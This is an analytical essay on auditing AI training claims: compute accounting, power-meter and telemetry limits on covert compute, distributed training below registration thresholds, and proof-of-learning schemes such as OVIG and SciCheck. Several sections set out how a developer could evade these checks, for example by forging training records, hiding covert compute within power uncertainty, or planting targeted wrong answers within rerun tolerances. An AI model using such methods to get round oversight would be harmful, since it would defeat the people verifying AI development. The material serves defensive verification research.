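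Gunn and colleagues connect this to a Talmudic rule under which the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to convict. They model a panel of 23 judges using modern estimates of jury error, and assume that each judge in a biased trial has a 95% chance of voting to convict. With a 1% chance of bias, the probability of guilt is about 59% if the judges vote 23 to 0 to convict, and about 79% if they vote 22 to 1. They warn that the exact probabilities are unlikely to be right, partly because judges talk to each other.

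The last example has almost the same mathematics as a spoofed audit. Cryptographic software often needs to know whether a large number is prime, and the Rabin–Miller test catches a number that isn't with a probability of at least 75% per round. After k rounds, the chance of missing it is at most 4^-k, so 64 rounds should bring it down to 2^-128. However, a memory fault can flip one bit of the program and make it accept everything. Gunn and colleagues estimate the probability of such a fault at 2.6 × 10^-13 over a month without a reboot. Calling this p_f, they get

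probability of accepting a false prime = 4^-k × (1 − p_f) + p_f

This is the common-cause formula with c = p_f and r = 1/4. After about 21 rounds, the memory fault is the larger risk, and the other 43 rounds barely reduce the overall error rate. The final error rate is more than 2^80 times that of the algorithm alone. Error-correcting memory solves most of the problem because it reduces p_f, which extra rounds don't affect.

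Gunn and colleagues recommend giving a decision rule an upper threshold as well as a lower one, so that suspiciously consistent evidence does not count as proof. This makes sense when errors come from cosmic rays or badly run identity parades, which do not adapt to the rule, but a forger who knows about the upper threshold can keep the faked evidence below it.

### Mrs Stewart's cards

The physicist E. T. Jaynes discusses deliberate deception in *Queer uses for probability theory*, a chapter of his book *Probability Theory* (2003). The section *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers* describes a card-guessing experiment in which Gloria Stewart reportedly gave 9,410 correct answers in 37,100 trials. With a one-in-five chance on each card, luck would have given her about 7,420, with a standard deviation of 77. The results favor a telepathic hit rate of 25.36% over pure chance by a Bayes factor of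 about 10^136. Jaynes put his prior for telepathy at around 10^-10, so if telepathy and chance had been the only possibilities, he would have had to believe in telepathy.

Mrs Stewart's reported score in the telepathy experiment could also have come from mistakes in the records, her use of a small mirror, or experimenters leaving out her bad days or inventing the whole thing. Jaynes groups all of these under deception, whether or not anyone intended it. Deception could produce the reported score about as easily as telepathy could, so the score barely changes the odds between the two.

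Suppose a reader gives deception a prior probability of one in 1,000. Telepathy then starts out ten million times less likely than deception, and stays that way however many cards Mrs Stewart gets right. Chance becomes less plausible with every batch of cards. At the reported hit rate, deception becomes more likely than chance after about 800 trials, and the remaining 36,000 make deception practically certain. The extra successes therefore make the reader surer that something was wrong with the experiment.

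In an audit, the true claim corresponds to telepathy, the unskilled violator to chance, and the full spoof to deception. Most audit claims are far more plausible than telepathy before any evidence comes in, so a good record can still leave the auditor fairly confident. But if a full spoof matches honest records exactly, no record, however long, changes the odds between a true claim and a full spoof.

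Later evidence suggested deception. In 1978 Betty Markwick reported that Samuel Soal, who ran the experiments, had manipulated data in a similar series with another subject, Basil Shackleton, and her findings discredited his other results too. Twenty-one observers had each monitored the Shackleton series and said they were satisfied with the conditions, but their agreement did little to rule out manipulated score sheets.

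Jaynes's argument implies that an honest operator can tell the truth to perfectly rational people and not be believed. This happened to Jaynes himself when he and G. L. Bretthorst developed a method of signal analysis that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. At first, other researchers found it easier to suspect them of being charlatans. They won the doubters over by publishing many worked analyses and giving away the software, so that anyone could try the method on data of their own choosing. Further success on data that Jaynes and Bretthorst had picked would have done much less to rule out deception.

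### Five premises behind the limit

Inspection designs leave Bayes' rule intact. They change the premises that keep c high or make a high c matter, of which there are five:

1. **The operator controls the channel.** If every record passes through its hands, one capability may be enough to fake them all. As *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) puts it, "altered evidence supports any narrative".
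2. **The operator can prepare answers to known questions.** It then needs to produce only the answers the auditor will ask for, which is easier than keeping a whole false history consistent.
3. **The operator has ample time and resources.** A fake that takes months of skilled work is no obstacle to an operator that has the months and the staff, but it may be impossible by tomorrow morning.
4. **The checks share a cause of failure.** If two groups of checks each had a 5% chance of a full spoof and nothing in common, the chance of both failing would be 0.25% and the ceiling on B would rise from 20 to 400, which is why independent channels are so valuable.
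5. **The auditor must reach high confidence rather than deter.** Five checks in the first table catch nearly 95% of violators. That may be enough to discourage an operator that is unsure whether its fake will work and faces a large penalty if it doesn't. It is not enough for an auditor who starts from even odds and has to be 99% sure that the claim is true.

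## Measuring compute use from outside

A violator's records can look honest even if nobody has faked them, because a genuine reading may fit a true claim and a false one equally well. This is a particular problem for the compute claim. The auditor wants to know how many operations a data centre performed, but she can't count them from outside, so she has to work out the total from the number of chips, the counters inside them or the electricity they use.

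### Chips, counters and power

A chip inventory gives an auditor only a maximum, such as the 10^26 operations that ten thousand chips could perform in 116 days without a pause. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that utilisation, the share of its peak rate that a chip achieves, ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software. The same chips could therefore have performed anywhere from less than 10^24 to about 9 × 10^25 operations in that time.

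Telemetry is a chip's readings of its own state, such as its temperature, clock speed and memory use. These readings help distinguish an idle chip from a busy one, but a chip can look busy while it waits for data.

Power is more closely tied to computation because every operation takes energy, but some operations take much more than others. Baker and colleagues expect that one set of readings may leave the auditor with a "menu of options": one number of operations if the chip was training a model, and another if it was answering users' questions. The operator would then have to produce the results of one of the options.

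### Compute accounting

Compute accounting takes two calculations:

computation performed = chips × peak rate × utilisation × active time

unexplained computation = computation performed − checked workloads

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies make the first calculation for every customer, compare the result with the chip-hours they billed, and report the totals twice a year. The companies would probably also need to share information, since a customer could spread its work across several of them.

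The subtraction is very sensitive to utilisation. Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second, run for 100 days, and the auditor has checked workloads totalling 3 × 10^25 operations.

| Utilisation | Computation performed | Unexplained computation |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3.02 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| 40% | 3.46 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| 50% | 4.32 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

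From the first row to the last, utilisation rises by less than half, but unexplained computation grows 55-fold. An auditor who knows only that utilisation was between 35% and 50% can't tell whether the developer declared nearly all its computation or left out a large training run.

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to account for compute use. First, the auditor can assume that the operator ran the declared work efficiently, calculate how many chip-hours it needed, and ask about the rest. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the aim as showing that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Second, the auditor can estimate the number of operations from measurements such as power. Third, she can check that each chip's pattern of power use over time matches a workload she has already verified, though Baker and colleagues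 warn that workloads of different sizes might produce the same pattern.

An auditor who assumes a utilisation figure again faces a trade-off between false alarms and misses. If the chips in the example ran at 40% and she assumes 50%, the declared work accounts for only 80% of the chip-hours, and an honest operator has to explain the other 20%. If she assumes 40% and the operator can reach 50%, she could miss 8.6 × 10^24 operations. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the figure on what similar chips have achieved in practice, and giving technical help to operators that fall short of it.

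### When the chips do more than the declared run

Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10^25 FLOPs, and the auditor finds that the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Both figures may be correct. For each batch of data, a forward pass calculates the model's outputs and a backward pass works out how to adjust the parameters. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again. The auditor's figure includes these repeated calculations, but the declared figure may not.

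Hardware FLOPs include repeated calculations, which model FLOPs count only once. If the developer declared model FLOPs and the auditor measured hardware FLOPs, either recomputation or an undeclared training run could explain the difference of 5 × 10^24 FLOPs.

The auditor can at least check whether recomputation could account for the whole gap. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the forward passes account for a third of the declared run, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Repeating all of them once brings the total to 1.33 × 10^25. The developer still has to explain about 1.7 × 10^24 operations, perhaps by showing that it recomputed some results more than once or repeated work after a crash. Baker and colleagues propose setting a limit in advance on the ratio of hardware to model FLOPs. Banning recomputation would simplify the accounting but make training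 much less efficient.

Recomputation can also decide whether a model counts as large under the law. A run of 8 × 10^25 model FLOPs is below a threshold of 10^26, but repeating every forward pass once brings the FLOPs the hardware performs to 1.07 × 10^26. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends excluding recomputation and "discarded branches", versions of a model that the developer tried and abandoned. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that both should count, because exemptions encourage developers to move work into the exempt categories.

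The Forum has a point about recomputation, which doesn't make the finished model more capable, but a developer may learn from discarded branches how to train the final model. An auditor mainly needs both totals, which the itemised reports that Casper and colleagues recommend could provide.

### Is the chip training a model?

Telemetry may be more useful for identifying the kind of work than the amount. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) presents a classifier that uses nine counters, read once a second, to detect whether a GPU, the type of chip most often used for AI, is training a model. The data came from 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, totaling about 117 GPU-hours. There were 867 training runs, 421 of them disguised, and 352 runs of inference, in which a trained model processes new inputs. The other 185 included scientific simulations,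 video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of 30-second telemetry samples. It recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work as training. Against an adversary who knew how an earlier version worked, its detection rate for disguises it had not seen before fell to between 43% and 87%.

If an operator claims that a chip is not training and the classifier also labels it as not training, the ordinary error rates give a Bayes factor of about 88. At the lower detection rates, this factor is only between 1.7 and 7.5, assuming that the false alarm rate stays at 3.1%. Checking more periods may not help much, because a disguise that works once may well work again. False alarms could also create a lot of work for an auditor. At the same 3.1% rate, a site with 10,000 chips doing other work would produce about 310 false alarms every 30 seconds.

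Larger jobs were harder to disguise. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread across several GPUs, even when it had not seen the disguise before. This is encouraging because frontier training uses thousands of GPUs. However, the tests used no more than eight at a time.

All these results assume that the operator can't tamper with the counters or replace their readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) points out that software under the operator's control reads the counters, and instead uses an auditor-owned probe on a single GPU's power supply. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) looks for signs of activity that an auditor can observe without trusting the chip or its host computer. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a regular rhythm in a whole site's power draw that training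 produces and inference does not.

Even with a perfect classifier, the auditor would learn only how many hours the chips spent training. She would still need to know their utilisation to convert those hours into operations.

### How much a power meter can miss

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, ask how much covert compute, meaning computation that the operator performs and does not declare, a power reading would fail to rule out. They make two assumptions in the auditor's favour. The meter is perfect and nobody can forge its readings. The declared computation also really took place, which the auditor would have to establish separately, for example by re-execution. The operator controls everything else. The energy used is then

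energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + covert operations × energy per covert operation + overhead

The meter measures total energy use and the operator declares its number of operations, but the auditor doesn't know the overhead or the energy per operation. Overhead includes cooling and the power a chip draws when idle. The energy per operation depends on the number format (how many bits represent each number), the values the chip multiplies, where it stores them and the voltage. On an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU launched in 2020, the energy per operation varied by a factor of 13.5 with the format and 1.9 with the values.

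Kimpson and colleagues measure covert compute in units of one machine, which is the number of operations the chip could perform during the observation period at its published peak rate for the declared number format. For an A100 using 16-bit numbers, that rate is 312 trillion operations a second. Covert compute can exceed one machine because covert work may use a faster format. An A100's peak rate for 8-bit numbers, for example, is twice as high.

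The upper limit is 1.16 machines, which the model reaches when declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity. The chip then performs 131 trillion declared operations a second. Even after checking that they used 16-bit numbers, the auditor knows only that each took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), which leaves 143 watts of uncertainty. The overhead adds another 41 watts. A covert operation takes at least 0.51 picojoules, so 184 watts could power about 361 trillion of them a second, or 1.16 machines. At the 8-bit peak rate, the chip has just enough time left to perform that many. The limit is lower at other levels of declared work, because less declared work reduces the uncertainty about energy and more leaves less time for covert operations.

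For the lower limit, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of real runs on a second A100. One run in each pair did only the declared work, and the other added covert work. They counted the covert work as hidden if the run's energy use was less than three standard deviations above the average for runs without it. The most they hid was 0.41 machines' worth of work, when the declared work used 21.6% of capacity.

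### Between 0.41 and 1.16

The two limits differ partly because the model sets every unknown quantity to the value that most favors the violator, and a real run may not be able to combine those values. At 21.6% of capacity, the model allows 0.72 machines, but the experiment reached only 0.41. The model also uses published peak rates, but the test programs ran more slowly and, above about 24% of capacity, could no longer fit the covert work into the time available. Using the measured rates lowers the upper limit from 1.16 to 0.91.

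A more skilful violator might hide more than 0.41 machines. The upper limit is also uncertain, because Kimpson and colleagues could not control the chip's clock speed or voltage, and a violator who could might have a wider range of energy use to work with. They also read the chip's own energy counter. An external meter would include power losses and cooling that the counter misses, which would probably raise the limit further.

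Neither limit, however, shows how much useful AI work a violator could hide. The lowest-energy operations in the model multiply zeros, which accomplishes nothing. Kimpson and colleagues also measured blocks from a real language model, which used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, compared with 0.54 for the covert operations in the 0.41 experiment. If 2.53 is put into their formula and nothing else changes, the upper limit falls from 1.16 machines to about 0.40. The lower figure is probably more relevant to an auditor worried about secret AI work.

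### Narrowing the limit

More information would help, and so would assumptions about what a violator wants to do. Each row of the table includes the conditions from the rows above it.

| What the auditor knows or assumes | Upper limit, in machines |
|---|---|
| The power reading and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-executing it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
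| Covert operations cost at least as much as those in the tested language-model blocks | 0.071 |
| The chip was busy throughout, which narrows the range of overhead | 0.059 |

To lower the limit to 0.34, the auditor must know the operator's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of establishing it is ready to deploy. Without the clock speed, re-execution lowers the limit only to about 1. Kimpson and colleagues also assume that the auditor's chips and the operator's differ by 0.05 picojoules in the energy they use per operation. Three further A100s gave results within 2–3% of the original, but a different make of chip might not. If the difference were 0.2 picojoules, the limit would be 0.54.

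Knowing that covert work used 16-bit numbers would reduce the original limit from 1.16 to 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues consider this format likely for frontier training. In the last row of the table, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from overhead, and a trusted direct reading of overhead would halve the limit to 0.030.

These fractions can still amount to a lot of computation. Ten thousand A100s could perform 2.7 × 10^25 16-bit operations in 100 days. Kimpson and colleagues studied one chip at a time and have no formula for a whole data centre, but if the same fractions applied, the auditor could miss about 1.1 × 10^25 operations at 0.40 machines and 1.6 × 10^24 at 0.059. The first figure is above the 10^25 FLOPs at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on a model's developer, and the second is well below it. Power readings could therefore help enforce a threshold of 10^25 at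 a site like this, but only if all the conditions in the table held.

### A perfect meter is not enough

Even with a perfect meter, an auditor cannot determine from energy use alone how many operations a chip performed. A chip that uses 200 joules may have performed 100 operations at two joules each or 200 at one joule each.

Monitoring for longer doesn't help either, because it averages out random meter errors but not uncertainty about the energy per operation. A violator that can hide the same fraction of a machine's capacity every day can hide 100 times as much over 100 days as in one. If it keeps its covert work small enough to pass the power check whenever an honest operator would, passing has a Bayes factor of 1, so it is no evidence of compliance.

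The auditor would do better to measure something else as well, such as clock speed, which Kimpson and colleagues suggest an antenna beside the equipment might detect. Tracking moment-to-moment changes in power could also help, because real chips can't change speed and power use arbitrarily.

### Chips that nobody declared

This applies only to chips the auditor knows about. Covert work on declared chips may appear as unexplained computation, but work on undeclared chips won't be recorded in the accounts.

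Scher and Thiergart recommend following chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, which makes the supply chain easier to monitor. Inspectors could count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart also warn that distributed training, in which chips at separate sites train one model over a network, could let many small data centres act as one large one.

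Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulates how much distributed training could be done using sites small enough to stay below every registration threshold that Rahman found. Each site has no more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100s, a common data-centre chip. The sites communicate over ordinary broadband and have up to two years to finish training.

| Threshold crossed (FLOPs) | Sites | Chips | Hardware cost | Compute needed for an equally good model at one site |
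|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | 544 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | about 75,000 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The last column adjusts for the losses from spreading out the work and from training a model that is too small for its computing budget. In the bottom row, $3.8 billion of hardware produces a model about as good as one trained at a single site with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOPs, the estimated training compute of GPT-4, which was released in 2023. This result does not support Rahman's conclusion that distributed training could match current frontier models.

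The estimates for larger runs are also uncertain. The largest published run using this family of methods trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters and used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOPs. Most of the simulator's efficiency estimates come from experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model training in parallel, while the largest simulated runs use thousands. Rahman is confident that distributed training can cross the thresholds, but is not confident about the exact cost above 10^26 FLOPs.

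Distributed training undermines rules that apply only to large clusters. Rahman recommends countermeasures including a registry of chips with location checks, short-notice inspections, and a registration threshold based on memory as well as speed. The memory rule would raise the cost of crossing 10^25 FLOP by about half, and training a model of the same quality would take roughly five times as many sites. Rahman expects the registry to be highly effective against companies and other non-state violators, but only moderately effective against governments. The registry would also take years to cover all existing chips, because many can't report their location.

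A lower threshold requires a more complete registry. If the registry covered 99% of a million chips, the 10,000 it missed would be far too few for the 10^26 run in the table but more than enough for the 10^25 run.

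## Checking the records of a training run

A power meter can limit covert compute only if the declared work took place. An auditor can test this by re-executing the work, which is also the main way to check a claim about how a developer trained a model.

### Rerunning one segment

For *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud trained a small version of the language model GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. To check a run like this, an auditor needs the starting weights (the initial values of the parameters), the training data in the order the developer used it, the code with all its settings, and the checkpoints.

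She picks one of the 18 segments, loads the checkpoint at its start and runs the code on the data declared for the next 1,000 steps. She then compares her weights with the developer's next checkpoint:

error = D(rerun end, recorded end) ÷ average of D(rerun end, start) and D(recorded end, start)

D is the straight-line distance between two sets of weights. If both runs moved the weights 10 units from the start and finished 0.4 units apart, the error is 4%. The segment passes if the error is below a tolerance the auditor has set.

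Choi and colleagues point out that a government rerunning every training run in full would need as much computing power as all the developers it audited put together. Auditors therefore rerun a sample.

### Faithfulness and uniqueness

Baker and colleagues distinguish two properties that a training record should have. A record is faithful if running the declared work produces the declared results. It is unique if nobody could feasibly have made a faithful record without doing the declared work.

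Rerunning a training record tests only its faithfulness, meaning whether the recorded steps produce the finished model. A record could list the finished model as its own starting point and declare no training. It would reproduce perfectly but reveal nothing about where the model came from. Any auditor would reject that record at a glance, but she may not recognise a subtler one with the same flaw.

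Faithfulness makes an honest operator likely to pass, and uniqueness makes a violator unlikely to. If some violators can make false records that reproduce correctly, the 1/c ceiling applies even when the auditor reruns all 18 segments.

Choi and colleagues build both properties into their definition of a valid protocol. The auditor must accept an honest record with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and reject any false record that a forger could feasibly compute with probability at least 1 − δ₂. A pass would then have a Bayes factor of at least (1 − δ₁)/δ₂, which is 99 if δ₁ and δ₂ are both 1%. But they could not prove that any practical protocol meets the second condition, because deep learning theory is not advanced enough. They tested a list of attacks instead, so an auditor has to judge δ₂ much as she judges c.

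Baker and colleagues list further constraints that would make a false record harder to produce. For example, the auditor could require intermediate results, as well as final weights, to match, or check that the model improved at the rate expected from established trends. Compute accounting could also limit how much computation a forger has. It is unclear which combination would be enough.

The developer also supplies the code, which could be written to deceive the auditor. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that it has the normal structure of a training program. They expect this to be easier than searching for hidden functions in software generally, because the auditor only needs the code to behave properly on the recorded inputs.

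### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021 to settle who owns a model. The claimant hands over checkpoints and training data, and a verifier reruns the training between a few of the checkpoints. If the results match the claimant's checkpoints, this is meant to show that the claimant did at least as much computation as training the model required. The scheme aimed to stop only forgers who would use less computation than an honest trainer.

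Choi and colleagues summarise two weaknesses that other researchers had found by 2022. Some researchers made false records that reproduced correctly, so the scheme lacked uniqueness. Others showed that a record with a modest share of false checkpoints would usually pass, because the verifier could feasibly rerun only a tiny fraction of it.

Choi and colleagues set a harder goal, which they called proof-of-training-data. They wanted to establish exactly which data produced a model, even against any forger with feasible resources. Their protocol applies tests that need little compute to every segment and reruns only the suspicious ones. It also derives the starting weights and the data order from a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole dataset. Changing a single bit of the data would produce a completely different order, which makes it much harder to tailor a false dataset to a particular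 model.

The main cheap test uses the fact that models briefly remember what they have just seen. Loss measures how badly a model predicts an example, so

memorisation = average loss on held-out examples − loss on the training example

This score should jump for the examples in a segment once the model has trained on them. If the developer skipped some, their jumps will look like those of held-out examples, which gives the auditor an upper estimate:

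share skipped ≤ share of declared examples with low jumps ÷ share of held-out examples with low jumps

Suppose the auditor defines "low" as the bottom 10% of held-out examples, and 4% of the declared examples fall in that range. The developer then skipped at most about 40% of the declared examples.

This test used 1% of the training data to distinguish honestly reported GPT-2 training segments from ones in which as little as 5% of the data was skipped. Choi and colleagues estimate that all their new tests together use 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any reruns.

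The protocol is much weaker against added data, because an auditor can't test for examples she doesn't know about. The memorisation test did not detect the addition even when a segment contained 50% more data than declared. The size of the weight change did reveal that addition, as well as a 5% addition of code to web-text training data. But a modest amount of extra data in a few segments could escape both tests. Choi and colleagues say that the protocol cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by particular inputs). The weakness against added data is the most serious gap for an auditor, because undeclared training data makes a training claim false.

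The protocol also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model generates data as it trains, so nobody can fix the data order in advance. The Illinois Act counts reinforcement learning towards its threshold, so an auditor would need another way to check that part of the total.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) object that models may not always memorise recent data in this way. Choi and colleagues found that the effect grew stronger with size in models of up to a billion parameters, but appeared weaker near the end of training.

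### Why intuitive tests failed

Each of these schemes looked secure until somebody tried a new attack. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, blame the way researchers chose their tests. The researchers relied on intuition, or looked for features that honest training runs shared and rejected records without them. This approach shows how often honest records pass but gives little evidence of what a forger could imitate.

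Some schemes check training records by rerunning the training, and forgers had already defeated these with false records that reproduced correctly. Other schemes check only statistics of the checkpoints. Chang and colleagues were the first to break these, using a slightly modified version of a known attack. The schemes' designers had assumed that a forger would have far less data than the honest trainer, perhaps a tenth as much, but honest trainers may use public datasets that anyone can download.

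*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested how well statistical detectors identify fabricated training records. The experiments used small networks of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, and the fabricated records included training that had never happened. Given one fabricated and one honest record, three detectors picked out the fabricated one at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet on two of the three types of network, one of the same detectors distinguished runs with corrupted training labels from honest runs at least 98% of the time. An auditor who had tested that detector only on corrupted labels would have greatly overestimated its ability to identify fabricated records.

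Chang and colleagues divide the attacks that matter into those that manipulate the training algorithm and those that fabricate the data. Manipulating the algorithm gives the data less influence on the checkpoints than it would have in honest training, while fabricated data does not resemble what the model was supposed to learn from. Both kinds of attack should make it hard to reconstruct, from the algorithm and checkpoints alone, a dataset that reproduces the checkpoints and also looks genuine.

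The verifier tries to generate artificial data that would lead to checkpoints similar to the recorded ones. She then trains new models on this data and measures their accuracy on real test data. She does not need to see the original training data. In experiments, this method resisted the attacks that had defeated earlier schemes.

It was built for ownership disputes, though, in which the verifier compares rival records and chooses the one that leads to the highest accuracy. An auditor usually has one developer and no rival record. Chang and colleagues also assume that a forger wants to use less compute than honest training would. A developer hiding a prohibited training run may be willing to use more, but compute accounting could rule this out by showing that it had no spare chips.

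### Identical code, different numbers

An honest developer can also fail a rerun, because the same code may give different results on different chips. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of addition, which may vary between chips. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

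A GPU splits a large sum among thousands of parallel threads. Srivastava and colleagues explain that different types of GPU divide the work differently because their processing units vary in number and size, and that memory delays can further change the order of addition. In their tests, three types of GPU produced different models from the same data order and random seed, even with the software's deterministic settings turned on. Such models can have similar overall accuracy but disagree on many individual predictions.

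The tolerance has to cover these honest differences, so a false record can pass if its error is within the tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues set each tolerance by rerunning segments of the verifier's own training. For one type of image classifier, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, where 1 is roughly the whole distance the weights moved. One segment in which only 35 of the 50 steps were genuine had an error of 0.58 and passed because the tolerance was 0.65.

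Many more fabricated runs passed because of sampling than because of loose tolerances. Nguyen and colleagues reran ten segments of each run. The table compares the pass rates with the standard prediction for ten random draws. It covers 45 fabricated runs for each type of network at each level.

| Share of the run fabricated | Predicted to pass, at most | Passed, across three types of network |
|---|---|---|
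| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

In the worst case, 22 of 45 forged runs passed, 21 of them because none of the segments picked for rerunning were fabricated. A pass therefore gives a Bayes factor of only 2 to 3 in favor of an honest run over one that is 10% fabricated. Rerunning 29 segments would catch at least 95% of such forged runs, though none of the forgers in these tests adapted to the check.

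An auditor also has to confirm that the segments join into one continuous run ending at the model she is auditing. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that SciCheck as they describe it does not require this check, but comparing fingerprints of the checkpoints would be enough to confirm it.

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran tests on larger models with a dishonest trainer who tries to make a model give particular wrong answers while staying within the check's tolerance, which the trainer knows. The check measures the distance between final weights, as proof-of-learning does. The table gives the share of 100 targeted answers that changed for each model.

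| Steps in each rerun | BERT-large (text classifier) | Qwen3-4B (language model) | ResNet-152 (image classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

Longer reruns need a looser tolerance because differences between honest runs build up over more steps. Saving checkpoints less often reduces storage, but it makes each rerun longer, so a dishonest trainer can deviate further and still pass this check.

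### Removing the differences

Srivastava and colleagues tried to eliminate the tolerance. In their method, the trainer and the auditor calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each intermediate step. The rounding usually removes small differences between GPUs' results, but occasionally two nearly equal results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, as 0.499 and 0.501 do when rounded to whole numbers. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor copies those choices.

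The method produced exactly the same weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU, both when training ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and when fine-tuning a 117-million-parameter GPT-2. Because the weights match exactly, the two parties can compare short fingerprints instead of whole checkpoints. If the final fingerprints differ, a binary search finds the first checkpoint that differs, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. Proof-of-learning would have needed over 140 times as much storage to reach a low but still nonzero error rate.

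The method requires the auditor to repeat the entire training run and the trainer to keep a log of rounding decisions. Su and colleagues estimate that a method of this kind adds 4.75 times as much computation as OVIG and needs about 1,150 times as much storage.

### A boundary on gradients

OVIG allows for differences between honest runs and measures them more carefully. It compares gradients, the lists of numbers that indicate how training should adjust each parameter. The auditor reruns an interval, then uses the same batch of data to calculate one gradient at her final weights and another at the trainer's. Su and colleagues prefer gradients because later operations, such as limiting the size of an update, can shrink the trace that cheating leaves in the weights.

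To set the boundary, they reran honest training on ten GPU models, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD, and recorded how much the gradients differed. They kept percentiles of the differences because a single average can hide a large deviation in a few parameters. They tripled each percentile value to leave a safety margin. An interval fails if its differences exceed the boundary at any percentile.

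The tests covered Qwen3-4B, ResNet-152, BERT-large and the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5. Even without the safety margin, the boundary rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps. With the margin, a boundary set under one configuration rejected at most 1.1% of honest intervals under another. It caught every case of four common deviations: leaving out part of a batch, reusing old gradients, calculating at lower precision and altering the input data.

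Su and colleagues also tested a trainer that knows OVIG's boundary and stays within it. This trainer passes by design, so they measured how much harm it could do. Without a check, it changed 86% of the targeted answers in Qwen3-4B and all of them in the two classifiers. Within OVIG's boundary it changed none, although Su and colleagues had chosen the answers that were closest to changing. When constrained instead by a memorisation test based on a simplified version of the proof-of-training-data protocol, it still changed 86% of Qwen3-4B's targeted answers.

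OVIG's figure is zero because the boundary made this kind of cheating ineffective, not because the auditor detected it. A pass is therefore good evidence that nobody used this method to change those answers, but it is no evidence that the trainer followed the declared procedure exactly, since the adaptive trainer broke it and always passed.

Testing the finished model would have been a poor substitute for checking the training records. In a separate experiment without OVIG's constraint, the attack succeeded on all ten of its targets in ResNet-152, while the model's overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

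OVIG increased computation by 14.3% when five checkers each reran a random 5% of the intervals, with 2,000 steps per interval, not counting the one-time work of setting the boundary. Its perfect detection rate applies only to intervals that somebody reruns. In a run of a million steps, the checkers would rerun 25 of 500 intervals. If the trainer had cheated in 50 intervals, the sample would include at least one of them about 93% of the time, but if it had cheated in only one, the chance of including it would be 5%.

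OVIG and controlled rounding were designed for outsourced training, where a customer specifies the model, data and code and pays someone else to train the model. But a developer under audit writes its own description of the run, and may write it after the run. This makes uniqueness a much bigger problem, and neither a tighter tolerance nor an exact match is enough to solve it.

### Better tolerances or more reruns

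Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI*, tested whether repeating an inconclusive rerun helps. The study concerns AI workflows, not training. Its workflow combined a language model, a document search and an outside tool, and the relevant experiments checked the language model's answers to questions.

The checker reran each question up to five times and measured how far the submitted answer was from each new one. It accepted the submission if the median distance was at most 0.608, a tolerance Alimoğlu had chosen because it separated honest repeats from answers to unrelated questions. On new questions, it accepted 44 of 45 honest pairs and rejected 104 of 105 unrelated ones.

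It did much worse against confident wrong answers to the right question. With one rerun it caught three of 29, and with five it caught two. One answer it accepted reversed the order of two Civil War battles. Repeated sampling makes the estimate of the distance more precise but does not change the distance itself, so a false answer within the tolerance becomes more certain to pass.

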